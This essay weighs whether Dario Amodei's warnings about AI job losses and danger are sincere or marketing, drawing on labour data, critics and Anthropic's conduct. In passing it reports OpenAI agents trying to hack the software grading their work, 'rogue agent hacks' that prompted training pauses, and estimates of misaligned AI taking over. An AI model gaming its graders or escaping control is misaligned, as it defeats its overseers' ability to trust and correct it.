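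The gap has widened since July 2025, when it was 15 percent by the same measure. It comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages and occupations, employment at these firms rose by 6 percent, and Brynjolfsson and his colleagues say they see no widespread displacement.

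The main criticism is that something other than AI may explain the gap. McCrory has pointed out that since 2022 the United States has had its largest labour market cooling on record outside a recession, and that beginners suffer first when firms do little hiring or firing. Job advertisements for software engineers have also been recovering faster than average since May 2025, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026). A general slowdown can't be the whole explanation, because young people's employment grew in the less exposed occupations. The Stanford economists still find the gap when they exclude technology firms or account for rising interest rates.

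The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for how educated the workers in each occupation are, so part of it may reflect a job market for graduates that is weak for reasons other than AI. Part of the gap predates ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge all this and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

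Economists at Brookings and Yale's Budget Lab, however, reported "stability, not disruption" when they tracked whether the mix of occupations in the United States was changing unusually fast. Brookings published their findings in *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* in October 2025, before the most capable agents existed. The economists warned that the greater risk would come when firms redesigned whole workflows around AI.

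Customer service is a likely place for job losses. McCrory and Massenkoff ranked its workers second in exposure, behind programmers, because businesses increasingly build Claude into software that does these workers' main tasks. Lichtenberg noted that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects slower growth in the occupation through 2034, but that is a 2025 projection and is not evidence that jobs have already been lost.

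Anthropic's own hiring may give a better idea of what comes next, since few companies use AI as heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. By August, its AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Managers now look more for judgement and independence, which beginners have had less chance to develop.

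The evidence so far fits a weaker version of Amodei's warning. Entry-level work in exposed occupations is getting harder to find, and AI is probably part of the reason. But an 11 percent fall in young people's employment is far smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. If the Stanford gap kept widening at last year's pace, it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030. For Amodei's forecast to come true, the decline would have to speed up, which he expects because AI is improving so quickly.

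### Did Amodei change his mind?

Amodei's public message about jobs has shifted twice since his Axios interview of May 2025. On 5 May 2026 he appeared with Jamie Dimon, the head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic event on financial services, and made the economists' argument himself. "If you automate 90% of the job," he said, "then everyone does the 10% of the job." A worker who used to spend a tenth of the week on the part AI can't do can now spend the whole week on it and get ten times as much of it done. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described this as a change of narrative.

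Amodei sounded gloomier a month later. In his June essay he saw a "decent possibility" that AI would cause significant and enduring job loss whatever anyone did, and wrote that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology". He proposed tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, wage insurance to top up the pay of people who have to take a worse job, and perhaps a universal basic income. In an ABC News interview he repeated the figures of 10 to 20 percent unemployment and half of entry-level white-collar jobs, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026).

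Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei made the May remarks either because new evidence had changed his view or because gloom had become politically damaging for Anthropic. The June statements make the first explanation unlikely, since someone persuaded that extra demand would protect jobs would hardly return to the old figures within weeks. His concern had not faded before the event either. On 30 April he told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that he was "still of the same order of concern", according to The News International.

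The two positions don't contradict each other, though. The 90/10 argument works while AI leaves 10 percent of the job undone. Once AI can do that part too, extra demand creates work for AI rather than people. Amodei had already described both stages for programmers in March 2025. Even in May he warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption". But he changed which stage he emphasised, choosing the more comfortable one in front of bankers. This makes his messaging inconsistent, more than his beliefs, and leaves the public unsure how worried he is.

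### LeCun's and Huang's objections

In April 2026, LeCun wrote that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing about the effects of technological revolutions on the labour market". He told people to ignore AI researchers on the subject, himself included, and to listen to economists who have spent their careers on it (Business Today, *'Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...'*, 2026).

This is good advice about the present. Economists' measurements are a far better guide to who is losing work now than anything an AI executive can say, and they mostly support LeCun's side. The advice is less helpful about 2030. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explicitly decline to predict future effects, and Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that lasting effects would probably take years to show up in the data. Economists' expertise also doesn't equip them to say whether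 AI will soon do the last 10 percent of a job. Amodei does know something about that, but for his forecast to hold, he must also be right about how employers will use the technology.

Huang called the idea that AI will wipe out half of all jobs "ridiculous" and said that executives who make such claims confuse jobs with tasks. The distinction is sound, and McCrory found no occupation in which Claude can do every task, which supports it. But Amodei's forecast was about half of entry-level white-collar jobs, which is far fewer. In the Bloomberg interview of 30 April, Amodei answered critics of this kind by saying that he had spent five pages of *The Adolescence of Technology* on the difference between tasks and jobs. He said his message was that "no doom is coming, but this is something we should see coming", and that short clips on social media made his warnings look like a marketing stunt.

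### How the forecast could still fail

If unemployment is still near 4 percent in May 2030 and beginners are finding office jobs about as easily as before, Amodei's forecast will have been wrong. It could still have been a good warning if it led people to prevent the job losses. He says he speaks about them so that governments and companies can prepare.

That defence needs evidence, or it would excuse any false alarm. Anyone making it would have to show that wage insurance, incentives to keep staff or similar measures were in place on a large scale, and that jobs survived where they applied and disappeared elsewhere. If jobs survived just as well without them, the better explanation would be that the economists' standard case was right about AI too.

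## Do his interests and his conduct suggest marketing?

Amodei has an obvious motive to exaggerate, since his company sells the technology he says will soon be enormously powerful. Anthropic's share listing on 19 November 2026 raised 81 billion dollars, the most on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But a motive doesn't show that he exaggerated, and his critics disagree about what he is doing. Some think he exaggerates the dangers of AI to sell it, some think he sincerely believes in dangers that don't exist, and others think the dangers are real and he understates them.

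### Fear as advertising

LeCun said "Don't listen to CEOs" in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), arguing that they "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". Quanta Magazine (2026) made a similar argument about system cards, the safety documents that AI companies publish with their models. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model but left out the prompts and human interventions that had shaped its behaviour. The magazine suggested that companies publish such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy".

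Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" in April 2026, after Anthropic said its Mythos model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. He compared this to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling bomb shelters to chosen customers for $100 million. But he also said some of the safety concerns were real, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*.

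Amodei replied to these critics in September, writing that Anthropic has always informed the public about AI's risks "even when this gets us accused of hype". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about those risks. Axios has pointed out that an honest warning can sound like an advertisement partly because AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, so their executives often warn about progress that nobody outside can check.

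The advertising theory explains some of Amodei's warnings better than others. A claim that a model can find thousands of security holes also promotes the model. But he has written that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, which gives a bank or a hospital a reason not to buy one.

### Regulatory capture

Safety rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. A $10 million audit would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion, but 10 percent from a startup that earns $100 million. In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Amodei responded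 with a statement describing Anthropic's work with the government (Nextgov, 2025, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*), and Anthropic called for a national standard.

Amodei has since pointed to two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that such exemptions spare them. His federal proposals of November 2026 are harder to explain as regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and as opposing any protection from lawsuits for companies that comply. A company seeking favourable rules would more likely ask for one weak national law and protection from lawsuits.

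Still, a speed limit at the frontier would make it harder for rivals to catch up with whichever company was ahead. Anthropic also supports export controls on advanced chips, which hold back its Chinese competitors. Both policies could help Anthropic even if Amodei proposed them purely for safety.

Huang complained that Amodei wants only Anthropic to build AI. On a podcast in July 2025, Amodei paraphrased the complaint as saying that he thinks nobody else can build AI safely and so wants to control the industry, and he called that "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard", as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. Anthropic said he had never claimed that. The investor Gavin Baker revived the accusation on a podcast in August 2026, saying that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company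 in the world at some point". Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks called this "hubristic" and repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Baker's claim is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei said.

After Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development in September, Sacks replied that AI companies could slow down without waiting for regulation. They can, and Anthropic delayed a training run two months later. Amodei's argument for regulation is that a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one.

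These critics have interests too. Sacks invests in technology companies, Altman is a direct competitor, and Nvidia loses sales to export controls. Capacity's *'Don't listen to CEOs'* (2026) reports that LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round to build an alternative to language models. He therefore benefits if people think language models are a dead end. Almost everyone in this argument has a financial interest, but that doesn't refute the critics, just as Anthropic's profits don't refute Amodei.

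### Raising money on alarm

In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argues that the warnings help AI companies raise money, because stories of rogue agents and civilizational disaster get press coverage and impress potential investors.

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, made almost the opposite complaint in a letter to Amodei on 5 October 2026, shortly before the share listing. He asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings "while warning those same Americans that your product could ultimately lead to their extinction". *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that the letter cited Amodei's 25 percent and an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Moreno thought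 such talk causes panic and doesn't tell people how AI could defend them. If he is right that the warnings should frighten investors, they seem poorly suited to selling shares.

Amodei had already rejected the claim that he is too gloomy in August, when he wrote on X, "I do not agree that my messaging has been disproportionately negative," and pointed to *Machines of Loving Grace* (Constantin, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*).

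The record listing shows that his warnings didn't put investors off, but investors had plenty of other reasons to buy, including Anthropic's rapid growth, so it isn't evidence that the warnings helped. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the simpler criticism that Amodei was very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Altman, who also endorsed a slowdown that month, said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026.

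### Dishonest or deluded?

In mid-2025 LeCun attacked Amodei's character on the social network Threads. "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. LeCun gave two possible explanations. Either Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or he had a "huge superiority complex" and believed that only he was enlightened enough to have access to AI. LeCun also called him "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems". Someone who is deluded can still be sincere, so LeCun was not simply accusing Amodei of hype.

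Amodei says he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 to roughly 95 percent over the next three or four years, and he says this is why he wants AI to speed up medicine. He also calls some doomers' arguments that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense". Someone who thinks there is a 75 percent chance of a very good outcome, and that careful work can improve the odds, has a coherent reason to build AI despite fearing it.

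RogerDearnaley, in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gives another argument for building powerful AI. Suppose somebody will build it whatever Anthropic does, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent if Anthropic gets there first but 40 percent if a rival does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first, staying in the race cuts the overall risk from 40 percent to about 33 percent.

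But Anthropic's presence could also make everyone hurry. If that added 10 percentage points to the risk no matter who won, the total would be about 43 percent, and Anthropic would do better to quit. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". LeCun's dilemma therefore leaves out a reasonable option, but that option depends on Anthropic's greater safety lowering the risk by more than the added speed raises it, and Amodei is badly placed to judge that impartially.

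### Too mild a warning

The columnist Parmy Olson thinks Amodei's proposals are too timid for the danger he describes. In September 2026, Amodei said he agreed with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic and written that the people who make AI sincerely think it might kill everyone this decade. Olson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that if Amodei truly agreed, he would halt his company's most advanced research, above all on recursive self-improvement. She cites as a precedent the voluntary moratorium that leading biologists called on some gene-splicing experiments in 1974. She thinks Anthropic could remain extremely valuable by helping businesses use the models it already has.

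Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted the sincerity of an earlier Anthropic proposal for a way to slow or pause AI worldwide. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," he told Scientific American in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Olson criticizes him more for hypocrisy than for hype, although she also thinks he tends to exaggerate. If she is right about the danger, the public should take his warnings more seriously than his company does in its plans.

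### Why a warning can be both believed and profitable

Amodei's optimism about the business and his fear of the technology both come from his trust in the scaling laws. Anyone who expects AI to keep getting more capable has a reason both to found an AI company and to worry about what it will build. An insincere salesman would also describe the product as astonishingly powerful, so the fact that Amodei's warnings help Anthropic is poor evidence of whether he believes them.

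Better evidence would be something a believer would probably do but a salesman probably wouldn't. Amodei is more likely to be sincere if he held the same view before he could profit from it, if people who gain nothing from Anthropic's success share it, if he acts on it in ways that hurt the company, and if he admits his mistakes.

### His views before Anthropic

Amodei was working on AI's dangers about five years before he had a company to promote. In 2016, while at Google, he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about how AI systems could cause accidents. One problem it covered was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. In 2026, OpenAI agents did something very similar when they tried to hack the software grading their work.

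So he very probably didn't invent his concern about safety to sell Claude. But he and his coauthors deliberately avoided extreme scenarios in the paper and used examples like a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. The paper doesn't show that he already saw a 25 percent chance of things going really badly, or that he expected powerful AI within a decade. He made those claims later, when he had a product to sell.

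### People who don't profit from Anthropic

Greenblatt's check of the coding forecast did not support Amodei, but he is about as worried as Amodei is. In the same Redwood Research article, he puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over the world within ten years at about 20 percent. This is arguably more pessimistic than Amodei's estimate, since it has a deadline and covers only one kind of disaster. Greenblatt accuses Amodei of hype and has no product to promote by agreeing with him.

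Coxon gave his warning as he left the industry, so advertising is an unlikely motive for him too. This agreement shows that people can hold views like Amodei's without being paid to. It is weaker evidence that the views are correct, because AI safety researchers read the same arguments and often know each other, so they could share the same mistakes.

### Acts that cost the company

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Froman asked Amodei what he would tell a cynic who thought Anthropic's talk of its mission was "all marketing". Amodei replied that the company had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race. He said this "had real commercial consequences". If his account is right, Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first hugely popular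 chatbot, which would be its most expensive safety decision so far. He also said that Anthropic had paid for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, for about four years before it had any commercial value, and had published the results.

His policy proposals are weaker evidence of his sincerity, because they cost him nothing unless a government adopts them. In the Axios interview of May 2025, he suggested a tax of perhaps 3 percent on the revenue AI companies earn from their models, and acknowledged that it was not in his economic interest.

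Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators roughly the same access to its work as an employee has. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is useful for the public to know, but it could also encourage shareholders. Amodei compares such evaluators to bank inspectors, but Karpf points out that bank inspectors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

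Anthropic has slowed its own training twice in 2026. It first paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause, so the incidents may explain Anthropic's pause better than Amodei's beliefs do. The second slowdown is more informative because he says no incident caused it. In November he announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

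Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though its researchers think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. He expects a larger effect from Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. If Anthropic continued this practice as AI took over the research, full automation of that work would come about two weeks later.

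The 2-to-3-day estimate measures how much the delay helps the world, but to judge sincerity we need to know how much it costs Anthropic. A late release could lose a company customers while doing almost nothing for safety. Nobody outside Anthropic can measure the cost yet. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished training one set of models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have caused the rise.

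Other decisions point the other way. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, which Amodei presented to the Council as proof of the company's commitment, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did. A pause by one company might achieve little, but Anthropic could have made that argument in 2023. It abandoned the pledge only as the technology got closer to the dangers the pledge was meant to address. The remaining commitment is Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, which the company would judge for itself.

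Amodei also promotes Anthropic's products. He gave Axios his warning about job losses after spending the day on stage praising what his new models could do. This is weak evidence that the warning was marketing, since a chief executive who believed it would still have products to launch. Mowshowitz concludes from the whole record that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. That is better conduct than one would expect if safety were only a slogan.

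### Admitting mistakes

Amodei's record is weakest on candour about his own forecasts. In October 2025 he told Benioff that some people thought his prediction about code was wrong, but that within Anthropic and several companies it worked with, "that is absolutely true". When Benioff asked whether AI was really writing 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied, "On many teams, you know, not uniformly."

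Greenblatt thought even this applied only to a minority of teams. Amodei took back much of the claim in his reply, but he didn't say the forecast had failed, and journalists reported the first version. A month earlier, he had said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code and that people thought his prediction was false because Anthropic had not fired 90 percent of its engineers. A better objection was that the low end of his range fell short of the 90 percent he had predicted.

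Greenblatt guesses that Amodei had only a vague idea of the figure and expressed it misleadingly. He still trusts the precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, because more people check them, but puts little trust in Amodei's offhand remarks. He is less troubled by the bold forecast than by Amodei's reluctance to admit that it failed. He also says Anthropic's leaders tend to leave convenient misunderstandings uncorrected, such as some employees' belief that the company would not push the frontier.

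Amodei can be frank about the industry. In August 2026 he conceded that Anthropic and its rivals "haven't yet delivered on our big promises", and called this the most accurate criticism of them. He added that most people now think the claim that AI will cure cancer is deceptive. But it is easier for him to admit that benefits are late than that he got a number wrong. Within a month he was again forecasting cures for most major diseases.

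### Lying and motivated reasoning

A liar says something he believes to be false, whereas a person engaged in motivated reasoning comes to believe what suits him, usually by scrutinizing unwelcome arguments more closely than welcome ones. He can then repeat the conclusion sincerely. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel sees this kind of self-deception in Amodei's call for a slowdown (Goertzel, 2026).

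Tests of sincerity can't rule out self-deception, because someone who has deceived himself will pass most of them. He may even make real sacrifices for the belief. A clearer sign is a series of judgement calls that keep favouring the same side. Amodei has concluded that a pause is infeasible, that having a careful company at the front of the race is best for safety, and that Anthropic is such a company. These conclusions are defensible, but they all allow Anthropic to keep building.

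Motivated reasoning explains his estimate of the danger less well. Someone who builds AI would be most comfortable believing it is safe, yet he puts the chance of things going really badly at 25 percent. Motivated reasoning is therefore more likely to have affected his view of what Anthropic should do about the danger than his belief that the danger exists. It could also have affected his dates, since expecting powerful AI in only a few years makes the warning more urgent and the company more valuable.
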